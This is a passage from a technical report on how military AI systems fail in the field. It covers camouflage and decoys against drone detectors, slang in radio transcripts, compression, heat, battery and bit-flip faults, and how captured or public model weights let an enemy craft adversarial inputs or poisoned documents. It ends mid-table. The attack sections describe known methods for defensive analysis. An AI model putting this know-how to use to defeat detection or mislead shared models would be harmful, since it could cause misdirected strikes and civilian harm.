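Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photos of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They measured its mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when labels are correct and boxes are well placed. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Its score fell to 54.1 with branches, 60.4 with netting and 75.4 with multi-spectral covers, which change a vehicle's surface but leave its outline fairly clear.

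These were mostly close-up photos taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was still easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was telling vehicle types apart. A drone looking for a vehicle under trees has to find it first, so its results could well be worse. Ihor Matviyuk, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. That is one manufacturer's estimate, but a manufacturer has little reason to understate what such systems can do.

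Russian troops have begun painting trucks with black-and-white stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the stripes make a truck unlike the images a drone's detector trained on, though a person still easily recognizes it. He expects each pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrain the detector, after which the Russians will change the paint. A truck with swirls has already appeared. According to RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), the effect also depends on the quality of the sensors and software, and on whether the drone has a thermal camera. Ordinary paint may do little to hide a hot engine from one.

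Inexpensive disguises have worked against image-recognition models. In 2023 Russia laid tires on the wings of parked aircraft, and the following year the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that many models had difficulty recognizing the aircraft with the tires on them.

Decoys are meant to cause false alarms, and the evidence on how well software resists them is contradictory. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that inflatable tanks and fake artillery confuse recognition software, but elsewhere says that AI can detect decoys that fool the human eye. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defense ministry makes a similar claim for its long-range drones, which it says compare shape, surface texture and heat. These accounts could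 all be true if the software recognizes familiar decoys but fails on new ones. For example, a cold inflatable tank is easy to reject with a thermal camera, but one with a heater inside might not be.

A burned-out tank causes the opposite problem, because the label "tank" is correct but the target is worthless. Unless the developer has included wrecks as a separate label, a drone may attack a vehicle that another drone destroyed last week. Thermal imaging can help here too. CSIS describes a drone by the American company Skydio whose thermal camera lets operators judge whether a vehicle was running recently or has been abandoned. A vehicle that is still burning, or one whose crew switched off the engine hours ago, could mislead the operators.

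### Jammed sensors

Jamming can change a model's input as well as cut its link. Recognition software on the pilot's ground station receives video by radio, including any static and missing frames. Software on the drone takes video directly from the camera, so it avoids these errors in its input.

Russia has jammed GPS over wide areas, and Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine's long-range drones can instead find their position by comparing the ground below with stored images. Snow, floods or heavy shelling can make the ground look different from those images. A drone may then misjudge its position and look for a truck in the wrong place, even if it recognizes trucks perfectly.

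### Radio talk, slang and code words

The same four kinds of shift affect language models. Their training data is mostly written text, while radio transcripts have half-finished sentences, misheard words and no punctuation. In Russian and Ukrainian military slang, "200" means a dead soldier and "300" a wounded one. A model that takes "two 300s" as a quantity of supplies misreads a request to evacuate two wounded soldiers. Abbreviations can have several meanings even within one army. American soldiers use "PL" for both a platoon leader and a phase line, a line on the map used to coordinate an advance.

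Code words are harder, because people choose ones that outsiders cannot guess. If "birch" stood for a bridge yesterday and stands for a supply dump today, no amount of general training will help. The software can look up a unit's own code words in the current list, but the model should mark the enemy's as unknown, because a fluent guess could send a drone to the wrong place.

Systems that process intercepted speech in several steps can make errors at each one. CSIS describes Griselda, a Ukrainian system that transcribes intercepted Russian audio, works out what the speakers mean, and extracts names and other details. Its founder estimates that it reduces human labor by 99%, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. If each of the three steps handled 90% of messages correctly and their errors were independent, all three would be correct for only about 73% of messages. Keeping the audio lets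 a linguist replay the few messages on which a decision depends.

### Less common languages

On OpenAI's translated exam questions, the smaller gpt-oss model fell furthest behind the larger one in less common languages. The gap is wider still against o3, one of the company's strongest models in 2025. These are the scores at the highest reasoning setting:

| Language | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
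|---|---|---|---|
| French | 80.2% | 84.6% | 90.6% |
| Arabic | 76.3% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| Swahili | 60.7% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Yoruba | 50.1% | 62.4% | 78.0% |

Scores fell between French and Yoruba, a West African language, by 12.6 points for o3, 22.2 for the larger gpt-oss model and 30.1 for the smaller one. A unit that loses its link and has to rely on a small model therefore loses the most accuracy in the languages its members are least likely to speak. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a score of 50.1% is about what a model would get if it knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest.

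At the lowest reasoning setting, the small model scored only 38.4% on carefully written questions in Yoruba. Yoruba speech over a poor radio, with slang and words borrowed from English, would probably be harder.

### What compression does to rare cases

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues compressed image classifiers, mainly by removing weights. Overall accuracy changed little, but the losses fell disproportionately on unusual images and categories with few training examples. The compressed models were also more sensitive to noise and blur.

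An average score can easily hide such a loss. Suppose a test has 1,000 images, and 10 show a rare air defense vehicle that may be the most important vehicle in the test for a pilot. If the parent model recognizes nine of those 10 and the compressed variant recognizes four, the five extra misses lower overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

Newer tests of language models show a similar pattern, at least under heavy or careless compression. Mekala and colleagues found, as did Thomas, that such compression tended to do the most harm in languages other than English.

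There is less evidence for military image models. Results from van Woerden and colleagues suggest that snow is a bigger problem for smaller models. However, they compared models of different sizes, not the same model at different precisions, so their results do not show whether rounding a detector's weights to 8 bits has the same effect.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar input is to look for low confidence scores. This requires no extra computation, but it would have failed in the Air Force test, where the program had high confidence scores and was mostly wrong.

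A better method measures how far an input lies from the training data. The developer runs known images through the model, records the activations from a late layer, and averages them for each type of vehicle. On the drone, the software measures the distance from each new image's activations to the nearest average. If that distance is greater than 99% of the distances for known images, the software flags the image. This can catch a truck with strange paint, but it is less likely to catch a good decoy, which may produce activations close to those of a real tank.

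Software can also compare a batch of recent images with a stored reference set. This method can detect gradual changes, such as the arrival of autumn, even when no single image looks odd. It can also detect a change in how often the model outputs each label. But collecting a batch takes time. At one image per second, a batch of 200 images takes 200 seconds to collect, during which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 5.6 km. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares three existing tools on speed and on how well they detect a shift. One of its examples is a search-and-rescue drone over a coast that looks different from the coasts in its training images.

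These detectors also make errors. A threshold that flags 1% of familiar images will produce 18 false warnings a minute on video with 30 frames per second. As with tanks, the rarer unfamiliar vehicles are, the larger the share of warnings that are false. If one vehicle in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the software flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest, only about 7% of its warnings will be right. An operator who gets that many false warnings will probably start ignoring them or turn them off.

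A detector that examines only images cannot identify a tank as captured, because the tank looks the same as it did before. Similarly, a detector that examines only the words in a message cannot identify a code word whose meaning has changed, because the word itself is the same.

### Why statistical guarantees fail

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Conformal prediction, for example, has a classifier output a list of possible labels and promises that the list will contain the right one at least 90% of the time, or at any other rate the developer chooses. It works roughly as follows:

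1. The developer runs 1,000 reference images with known labels through the classifier and notes the probability it gives each correct label.
2. The developer finds the value that 90% of those probabilities reach or exceed, say 0.3.
3. For a new image, the software lists every label with a probability of at least 0.3, such as "T-72 or T-90".

The guarantee holds only if the new images and the reference images are effectively random draws from the same source. Camouflage breaks that assumption. If half the vehicles are now camouflaged and the list contains the right label for only 60% of those, the overall rate falls from 90% to 75%. The software will still display 90%, because the method doesn't check whether the assumption is true.

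Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all vehicles. If 98% of vehicles are common types and the list is right for 91% of them, it can be right for only 41% of the rare ones and still reach 90% overall. Developers can set a separate threshold for each type, but they need enough reference images of each type to do so.

Statisticians can restore the guarantee for some shifts by giving more weight to reference images that resemble the new conditions. This helps if it has started to snow and the reference set has a few snowy photos, but it can't help with a paint pattern that appears in none of the reference images. An enemy who learns which patterns fool the detector will also use those more often, so the new images won't be a random sample.

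### More varied training images

Often nobody has the images needed to fix this by training on more conditions. Armed forces may have large stocks of overhead imagery but very few pictures of the same equipment from other angles. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a paper on software for spotting drones in flight, notes that images in bad weather are expensive to collect and label, and that existing collections often have too few.

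Developers therefore make artificial ones. Stein and colleagues used image-editing models to add camouflage to their ordinary vehicle photos. For comparison, they also drew plain black bars across the photos, which only teaches the detector to cope with hidden parts. These are the resulting mAP scores when a quarter of the training images were altered:

| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Branches and foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
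|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With camouflage added by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With camouflage added by Qwen after fine-tuning | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Camouflage had lowered the score by 29.8 points, and the best method recovered 13.1 of them without lowering the score on uncamouflaged vehicles. Even black bars, which almost anyone can add, recovered 5.8. But Qwen produced unconvincing multi-spectral camouflage, and training on it seems to have done slightly more harm than good. Fine-tuning Qwen on 14 pairs of images fixed that, and the multi-spectral score rose to 79.8 when half the training images were altered. The test set was small and the team used only one type of detector, so differences of a few points mean little.

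Image generators can also fill in missing weather and viewpoints. The prompts in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) include dust storms, motion blur, night vision and helmet-camera views. Stein and colleagues report that this work needed as few as eight real photos of each vehicle type. Someone still has to check the images, because their generator sometimes enlarged or removed a gun barrel, a detail that detectors need.

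Thermal images are harder to fake from ordinary photos. A color photo doesn't record whether an engine is warm, so software that converts it to infrared has to estimate this. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) finds large differences even between existing collections of infrared drone images, which vary in sensor, altitude, weather and time of day.

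It also helps to find out before deployment which conditions cause a model's errors. Alblas and colleagues used software to group test images by their surroundings, and a language model to describe each group in a few words. On photos of dogs, this method picked out artificial disturbances the team had added. On military images, the descriptions overlapped, partly because the backgrounds were so similar, and the team concluded that people still have to do much of this work.

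### Retraining near the front

Retraining on new images from the field is the most direct answer to a new kind of camouflage. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because such models are quick to retrain. The US Army wants to let soldiers and developers fine-tune models at the edge, although Heininger reports that available data and computing power will vary widely from place to place.

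Humphreys estimates that a detector would need thousands of images of striped vehicles. Stein and colleagues got a useful improvement from 360 real photos and 1,080 edited ones, so a developer might manage with far fewer real images. Even so, the side repainting its vehicles keeps the advantage, because repainting a truck may take an afternoon, and retraining, testing and distributing a detector usually takes longer.

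Field data is also incomplete, and retraining can make this problem worse. If a drone saves only the images in which its detector found something, the camouflaged vehicles it missed never enter the new training set. Also saving some random frames and having a person label them reduces this problem. A unit that is short of people may be tempted to let the old model label the new images, which would train the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes.

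Training a detector to recognize unusual-looking military vehicles can also make it flag more civilian ones. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, warned RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses must not label school buses as military. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, even a small rise in the false alarm rate would outweigh the extra targets found.

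Matviyuk instead limits where the software works alone. Aero Center considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets, and leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. That decision requires either a working link or a pilot who marked the target before the link failed.

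## Power, heat and hardware faults

An edge model can also fail on familiar input because of hardware problems. A hot phone may lose 40% of its speed within minutes, and a low battery can force a unit to use a smaller model or skip a check. More rarely, a hardware fault changes one of the model's stored numbers, sometimes without any visible sign.

### Why speed depends on memory

To generate one token, a chip has to fetch from memory every weight that the token needs. Fetching the weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the memory's bandwidth (how many bytes it delivers per second) sets a minimum:

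time per token ≥ bytes of weights read ÷ memory bandwidth

*EdgeReasoning* (Kubwimana and Huang, 2025) reports a memory bandwidth of 204.8 GB/s for Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer module for robots and vehicles. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 16 GB, all of which must be read from memory to generate each token, so each token takes at least 16 ÷ 204.8 = 0.078 seconds. Kubwimana and Huang measured about 0.10 seconds. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the minimum is 0.137 seconds, and they measured 0.187.

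Reading a prompt goes much faster than generating an answer, because the chip can process many tokens for each weight it fetches, so its speed is limited by arithmetic. Advertised chip speeds count arithmetic operations, so they can mislead a buyer about how fast a model generates answers. The Hailo-10H, an add-on processor for small boards, is rated at 40 trillion operations per second, but *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports only 6.9 tokens per second from it with a 4-bit model of 1.5 billion parameters. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about 72 seconds.

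### How long an answer takes

Besides the 10,890 tokens of input for a typical question, FitzGerald and colleagues assume 2,625 tokens of output, including reasoning. Dividing these by the speeds they measured for gpt-oss-20b gives the response time, if the software reuses no earlier computation:

| Machine | Reading the input | Generating the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air M3 | 30 s | 114 s | 144 s |
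| MacBook Pro M4 Max | 6.6 s | 27.6 s | 34.2 s |
| Computer with an RTX 5090 graphics card | 1 s | 10 s | 11 s |

Reusing work from earlier turns would save the MacBook Air about 22 seconds, but generating the answer would still take nearly two minutes.

A correct answer that arrives too late can be as useless as a wrong one. If an answer takes 144 seconds, a convoy moving at 30 km/h travels 1.2 km before it appears. A driver who asks about a bridge 1 km ahead will reach the bridge first.

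Delays also build up when a model works continuously. FitzGerald and colleagues give the example of a model that checks incoming signals once a minute, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 1,500 each time. A MacBook Air would need 93 seconds per run, so after an hour it would have finished 38 of 60 runs and would be working on data about 21 minutes old.

### How heat slows a chip

Nearly all the power a chip draws turns into heat. When the chip approaches a set temperature, the control software lowers its clock speed, which is called thermal throttling. If the chip keeps getting hotter, the device shuts down.

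In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a Jetson AGX Orin for 150 minutes in a chamber at 48 °C. Throttling began after 22 minutes, when the hottest part of the module reached 98.6 °C. From minute 45 onward, the wait for the first token was 2.4 times its baseline, while each later token took only 11% longer. Throttling probably delayed the first token more because reading a prompt depends on arithmetic speed. The clock speeds recovered only after a restart, which in the field would mean loading the model again. Abstreiter and colleagues measured first loads of 5 to more than 200 seconds on their small boards.

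A vehicle parked in the sun can be much hotter than that chamber. Lu and colleagues cite interior temperatures of 61 to 80 °C. At 65 °C, with a 14-billion-parameter model and the module's standard heat controls, 31.4% of requests missed the researchers' time limits. Their software, which predicts temperatures and adjusts clock speeds and workload in advance, cut that to 5.7%. However, the graphics processor drew about 50% more power, so a battery-powered unit would answer faster but run for less time.

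Phones slow down even at room temperature. Tummalapalli and colleagues had each device write the same long essay 20 times, with a one-second pause in between:

| Device | Fastest run (tokens per second) | Speed after warming up | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | 41.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 | 15% |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 6.9 | 6.9 | None |

The Samsung phone slowed down less, but its screen was off and its settings were chosen to limit heat. A laptop on battery power averaged 131.7 tokens per second without throttling. The researchers tested only one of each device, so another iPhone might slow down more or less. Abstreiter and colleagues ran fans at full speed and paused for 30 seconds between runs, so small boards would probably run slower in a sealed, dustproof case than they did in these tests.

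If the MacBook Air slowed as much as the iPhone did, generating the 2,625-token answer would take 195 seconds instead of 114. A developer who times one question on a cool device would not see this slowdown.

### A battery budget

A battery's running time in hours is its capacity in watt-hours divided by the power drawn in watts. The Jetson AGX Orin can run at 15 to 60 watts, according to Kubwimana and Huang. Military batteries vary in size, but a 150 watt-hour battery, used here as an illustration, would power the module for 10 hours at 15 watts or 2.5 hours at 60, not counting a screen, a radio or losses in the cables. The 18.84 watt-hour phone battery that Abstreiter and colleagues used as an example would last 75 minutes at 15 watts or 19 minutes at 60.

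The choice of model can matter even more than the power setting. Kubwimana and Huang compared two 8-billion-parameter models on 150 multiple-choice questions. An ordinary Llama model used 78 joules per question and got 58.3% right, while a version trained to reason at length used 4,206 joules and got 61.7% right. A 150 watt-hour battery holds 540,000 joules, enough for about 6,900 questions with the ordinary model or 128 with the reasoning one. Few units would give up that many answers for 3.4 percentage points of accuracy on such questions, though they might for a difficult calculation.

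These figures leave out the power a device uses while waiting. The laptop that Tummalapalli and colleagues tested draws about 15 watts when idle, so it would empty the same battery in 10 hours without answering anything. Under load, its own battery lost 12% over 20 runs that took about six minutes in total. At that rate the battery would last less than an hour, although the researchers estimate two to three hours.

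A low-power mode doesn't necessarily save energy. On a Jetson Orin Nano, Abstreiter and colleagues found that the 15-watt mode was about 2.5 times as fast as the 7-watt mode and used less energy per token. To save energy, it may be better to run the chip at 15 watts and switch it off sooner.

### How these limits become errors

Cutting the reasoning short is the easiest way to get a faster answer, but it can make a reasoning model less accurate than one that never reasons. When Kubwimana and Huang limited their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to 128 tokens, so that it answered within 10 seconds, its accuracy fell 34% below that of the ordinary Llama model.

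Switching to a smaller model also reduces accuracy. Of the models tested, only those with 1.5 billion parameters could answer in under 5 seconds, while a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model was the best choice when more than 30 seconds were available. With no time limit, the 14-billion-parameter model got 80.6% of the 150 questions right and a related 1.5-billion-parameter model got 38.3%. These results are for 16-bit models. The 4-bit versions ran two to five times as fast, so a large model compressed to 4 bits may meet a time limit that its 16-bit version is too slow for.

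*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) suggests that phone assistants switch to a smaller model or give shorter answers when the phone gets hot. This keeps the assistant working, but it may get a question wrong that it answered correctly when the phone was cooler. The screen should therefore show which model answered.

A unit short of power might also ask the model each question only once instead of several times. This may save less energy than expected, because a chip can generate several answers in parallel and fetch each weight only once for all of them. For the 14-billion-parameter model, four parallel answers used less than 1.5 times the energy of one. With answers limited to 128 tokens, a majority vote among 32 answers raised accuracy by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. With a limit of 512 tokens, accuracy stopped improving after about four answers.

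An image detector that slows down can miss frames. At 30 frames per second, the chip has 33 milliseconds to process each one. If heat raises the processing time to 50 milliseconds, the detector can handle only 20 frames per second and must skip every third frame. It may then miss a vehicle that is visible for only a moment between two buildings. Software that queues the extra frames instead of dropping them can do more harm. After 10 seconds the detector would be 3.3 seconds behind, and a drone flying at 100 km/h would have moved 93 meters since the camera took the picture.

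### What one flipped bit does

Radiation, aging parts and unstable power can turn a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. How much damage this does depends on the number format and on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number (float16) has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction:

value = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, the exponent becomes 30 and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. If the last bit of the fraction flips, the weight becomes 0.5005, which will hardly ever change an answer. The table below shows the same weight in four formats. The integer rows are for a block whose largest weight is 0.70.

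| Format | After the least harmful flip | After the most harmful flip |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 0.5005 | 32,768 |
| bfloat16 (8 exponent bits, 7 fraction bits) | 0.504 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 8-bit integer | about 0.50 | about −0.20 |
| 4-bit integer | 0.40 | −0.30 |

Storing weights as 4-bit integers limits the damage from most bit flips, because a flipped weight stays within the range of its block. A flip in the block's scale can do more harm. If the scale is a float16 number and its top exponent bit flips, every weight in the block becomes 65,536 times larger. With blocks of 32 weights, one bit in 144 is a top exponent bit, compared with one in 16 for a model stored entirely in float16.

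Error-correcting memory protects against many such faults. It stores extra check bits, each of which records whether a group of data bits has an odd or even number of ones. The groups overlap so that a single flipped bit makes a unique combination of checks fail, which identifies the bit to restore. Common versions can't repair two flips in the same block of data, though many can detect them. Some devices lack this protection, and it can't detect arithmetic mistakes. *ReaLM* (2025) assumes that error-correcting memory handles memory faults, so it studies only arithmetic faults.

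### What fault-injection studies found

Researchers running a fault-injection study flip bits on purpose and compare the model's answers with those from a fault-free run. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested three language models of 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters this way on 13 sets of tasks. One flipped bit in a weight lowered the average score of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 65.5% to 64.0%, and two flipped bits in the same weight lowered it to 61.9%.

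These averages combine many harmless flips with a few very damaging ones. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Phi scored 62.8% when the top exponent bit of an intermediate result flipped, and at least 80.5% when any other bit did. Models stored as integers recovered best from faults, followed by float16 and 32-bit numbers, with bfloat16 last, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

A fault in the arithmetic affects one calculation, but a damaged weight stays in use until someone reloads the model. On programming tasks, which require long answers, arithmetic faults during prompt processing lowered the models' average score from 42.4% to 40.2%, and weight faults lowered it to 38.2%. Mixture-of-experts models, such as gpt-oss-20b, may be less affected because they use only some of their weights for each token. In a test of a larger Phi model with this design, a weight fault lowered the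 score on science questions by 0.7 percentage points, half the drop in the ordinary Phi model. But a damaged expert may go unnoticed until the model uses it to answer a question.

Huang and colleagues also propose a check in which the software generates the first token of an answer twice and starts again if the two differ. The check caught 82% of the arithmetic faults that had lowered accuracy, and it lengthened the wait for the first token by only 3.4%. It is unlikely to catch a damaged weight, because both attempts use that weight and will usually produce the same token.

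A fault has more chances to do harm in an agent, since each step builds on the last. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 4,300 times for *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, each time with two flipped bits in one random weight. On household-device commands, the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and its average output grew by 51%. Most of the extra text came from runs in which the model repeated a single token until it hit the length limit. An operator would notice the repetition at once, but it still uses up time and battery power.

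Silent faults are harder to notice. In some runs the agent wrote fluently but issued a valid command with a wrong number, or sent a report to the wrong person. Rubey and colleagues describe such cases as few but don't say how often they occurred.

In one study, a damaged model completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 56% before the fault, so it would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. But it followed malicious instructions hidden in the text it was reading 43% of the time, up from 31%. This was a single fault, chosen because it had already caused such a failure. On average, faults hardly changed how often the agents followed hidden instructions.

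These results don't carry over directly to the image detectors on drones. A passing arithmetic fault might spoil only one frame, so comparing several frames would catch it. That check would miss a damaged weight, which could cause the same wrong label in every frame. Many detectors use 8-bit integers, which should limit the harm from a single bit flip, but measuring how much would require injecting faults into the actual detector.

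### From the laboratory to the field

A fault-injection study measures what happens once a fault has occurred. To estimate how many wrong answers faults will cause in the field, one also needs to know how often they occur:

wrong answers from faults = number of faults × average wrong answers per fault

Researchers can count faults faster by placing chips in a neutron beam. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) describes beams 10,000 to 10 million times as intense as natural neutron radiation at sea level. Fifteen hours in such a beam is equivalent to 17 to 17,000 years of ordinary exposure. The experiment used one graphics processor of an old design, and the beam hit only the chip, not its separate memory. It also did not measure faults from heat, vibration or a failing power supply, which may matter more in a vehicle.

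Real faults are also more varied than most injected ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million computing hours to simulate faults in the circuits of a modern graphics processor. A minority of the flips in the results were single-bit flips. Other faults turned a result into zero, infinity or an invalid number. Software can easily check for infinities and invalid numbers, but a zero may look like an ordinary result.

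None of these studies counted faults on military laptops, drones or vehicle servers in use, so their results can't be used to predict how many devices in a battalion will have one this year. On a single laptop, ordinary model errors are almost certainly far more common than hardware faults, since an undamaged gpt-oss-20b got most of OpenAI's short factual questions wrong. But a rare fault can still matter across a large fleet. If one device in 1,000 had a damaged weight each month, an army with 20,000 devices would have 20 new cases a month, and most would probably look like ordinary hallucinations.

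A unit can check for damaged weights without outside help, because the hash comparison that protects new model files also works on weights already in memory. If the hashes differ, reloading the model from an undamaged file repairs the error. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) also locates the damaged part by comparing the model's internal activations with those of a clean copy, which a second laptop could supply. If devices also logged every mismatch, memory correction and unexplained restart, armed forces would begin to get failure rates that laboratory studies cannot provide.

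## Captured devices and attacks on a shared model

Checking a hash can confirm that a device's weights are intact, but not that they are still secret. An enemy who captures a drone or laptop can study its model at leisure and look for inputs that mislead every other device with the same weights. If developers built the model from public weights, the enemy can start this work without capturing anything.

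### What a captured device contains

| On the device | What an enemy can learn |
|---|---|
| Weights | How the model responds to any input |
| List of labels | Which objects the model can and can't name |
| Confidence thresholds | How low a score must fall before the software ignores a target |
| Instructions and rules | What the developer told the model to do, and which outputs the software blocks |
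| Stored documents | Procedures, code words and frequencies |
| Logs | What soldiers asked, which may reveal their plans |

Knowing a model's detection threshold helps an enemy hide from it. If a drone ignores detections that score below 0.6, someone hiding a truck only has to lower its score from 0.9 to 0.59. FitzGerald and colleagues show that EdgeRunner's software can record and export logs of its use. These logs help a developer trace errors, but would also help an enemy who captured the device.

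The model weights on a captured device stay useful to the enemy for as long as other units run the same model, whereas a force can change its radio frequencies the day after the loss.

### White-box access

Someone who has a model's weights has white-box access to it. During training, software calculates how to change the weights so that the model gives a better output for a given image. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and calculate how to change the image so that the model gives a worse output. An image changed this way is called an adversarial example.

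Changes to an image can be too small for a person to notice and still alter the model's output because there are so many of them. A color image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million brightness values. If a slight change to each value lowered the score for "tank" by 0.000001, and the effects added up, the score would fall from 0.9 to zero.

White-box access also lets an enemy test thousands of paint patterns on its own computers, where the drones' owner doesn't see the attempts. Without the weights, the enemy has to try each new pattern on real vehicles against real drones, and may lose a truck if the pattern fails.

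An enemy who captures a working device can learn much about its model even if the weights stay locked. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) studied small image classifiers on low-power boards that output only a label. They estimate that 0.5 to 3.4 hours with a board is enough to collect the labels needed to train a copy. Their copies agreed with the originals on roughly five images in six. Images altered to mislead a copy cut the original's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% on a test with ten categories, but only from 86.1% to 73.4% on a test of whether a photo showed a person. The team used images from the datasets on which the originals had trained, which an enemy would rarely have, so copying a military model would probably be harder.

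### Captures in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have recovered AI-equipped drones from each other. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza (2026), summarizing a New York Times report, says Ukrainian officials found unencrypted data on the drone's Nvidia computer. Experts could view the terrain images it could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed what kinds of targets it was trained to attack. Other drones of this type failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

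According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone had reportedly learned to recognize propane tanks. A gas station owner who knew this could screen the tanks from view without access to the model's weights.

Ukrainians had already found the same type of Nvidia computer in the V2U drone, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), and in a downed Shahed-136 pictured by UNITED24 Media. Weapons with the same computer may still run different models.

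Russia has studied Ukraine's drones just as quickly. DroneXL (2026), also summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that a Russian center analyzed a downed Bumblebee two days after a strike in April 2025. The Bumblebee is an AI drone from a venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt. A month later, another Russian organization published a 49-page study of the drone. Its author traced one photo to a Reddit user who had found a broken Bumblebee in the garbage at a Michigan National Guard facility, so a force can also lose a device through careless disposal. The study concluded that there were no effective countermeasures, so examining the hardware had evidently not given the author a way to fool the model.

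In May 2026 Russian forces captured and took apart a Hornet, a larger strike drone from the same group of ventures. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* argues that Russia did not gain the drone's advantage because its software is proprietary. But a captor may still be able to read proprietary software, and the article gives no details of any encryption. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that Russia has collected the remains of many Hornets, so it has had many chances to try.

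None of these accounts describes either army using captured weights to design a misleading pattern, but an army that had done so would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Why one loss can affect a whole force

Suppose ten drones search for the same truck, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss is

0.2^10 = about 0.0000001, or one in ten million.

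If all ten drones run the same weights and there is a 20% chance that the enemy has painted the truck with a pattern that defeats the model, there is an 80% chance that every drone finds the truck and a 20% chance that none does.

| Situation | Average number of misses | Chance that all ten miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2 | 1 in 10 million |
| One shared weakness | 2 | 1 in 5 |

The average is the same in both rows, so testing the accuracy of single drones would not distinguish the two cases. Sending more drones helps greatly in the first case but not at all in the second. Real forces fall somewhere between the two, because even identical drones see a truck from different angles.

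DroneXL reports that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics has supplied more than 50,000 of its Underdog guidance modules. The software had reached its fifth version by summer 2025, so the modules may not all run the same version.

Copies of a language model can also share a weakness. If an enemy plants a document worded to make a certain model summarize it incorrectly, every staff section that uses the model may produce the same false summary. A headquarters that compares the summaries might trust them more because they agree.

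### Transfer between precisions

An attack transfers if an input designed to mislead one model also misleads another. Evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer between a full-precision model and a compressed version. Costa and Pinto's *David and Goliath* (2024) tested attacks designed on 32-bit models against 16-bit and 8-bit versions. Success depended heavily on the combination of attack and model, partly because rounding can erase small changes to an image and amplify larger ones.

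Huckelberry and colleagues found that their attack harmed an 8-bit model about as much as a full-precision one. On the ten-category test, it lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy by 47.3 percentage points and the full-precision model's by 44.6. They designed the attack on a copy trained from the target model's own answers, which may explain why rounding to 8 bits gave so little protection. A developer shouldn't count 8-bit storage as a defense.

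Extreme rounding of the input image blocks more attacks. *TREND* (2020) reports that attacks very rarely transferred to models that received images with only 1 or 2 bits per value, though some still succeeded. But 2 bits allow only four brightness levels, so a drone looking for a gray vehicle in shadow would lose much of the detail it needs.

### When the enemy already has the parent

Anyone can download gpt-oss-20b, the parent of EdgeRunner 20B, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot revoke access after release. An enemy therefore has white-box access to the parent even if no EdgeRunner laptop is captured. Fine-tuning may have changed the model only slightly, since FitzGerald and colleagues got their best results with very small adjustments to the weights.

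The best evidence on how much protection fine-tuning adds comes from image classifiers. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 352 models from 21 public parent models. They made about 20,000 comparisons between attacked models and stand-ins, which were other models fine-tuned from the same parent, as an enemy might make. They also tried attacks designed using only the parent.

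| Attack designed on | Target with only its last layers retrained | Target with all weights retrained |
|---|---|---|
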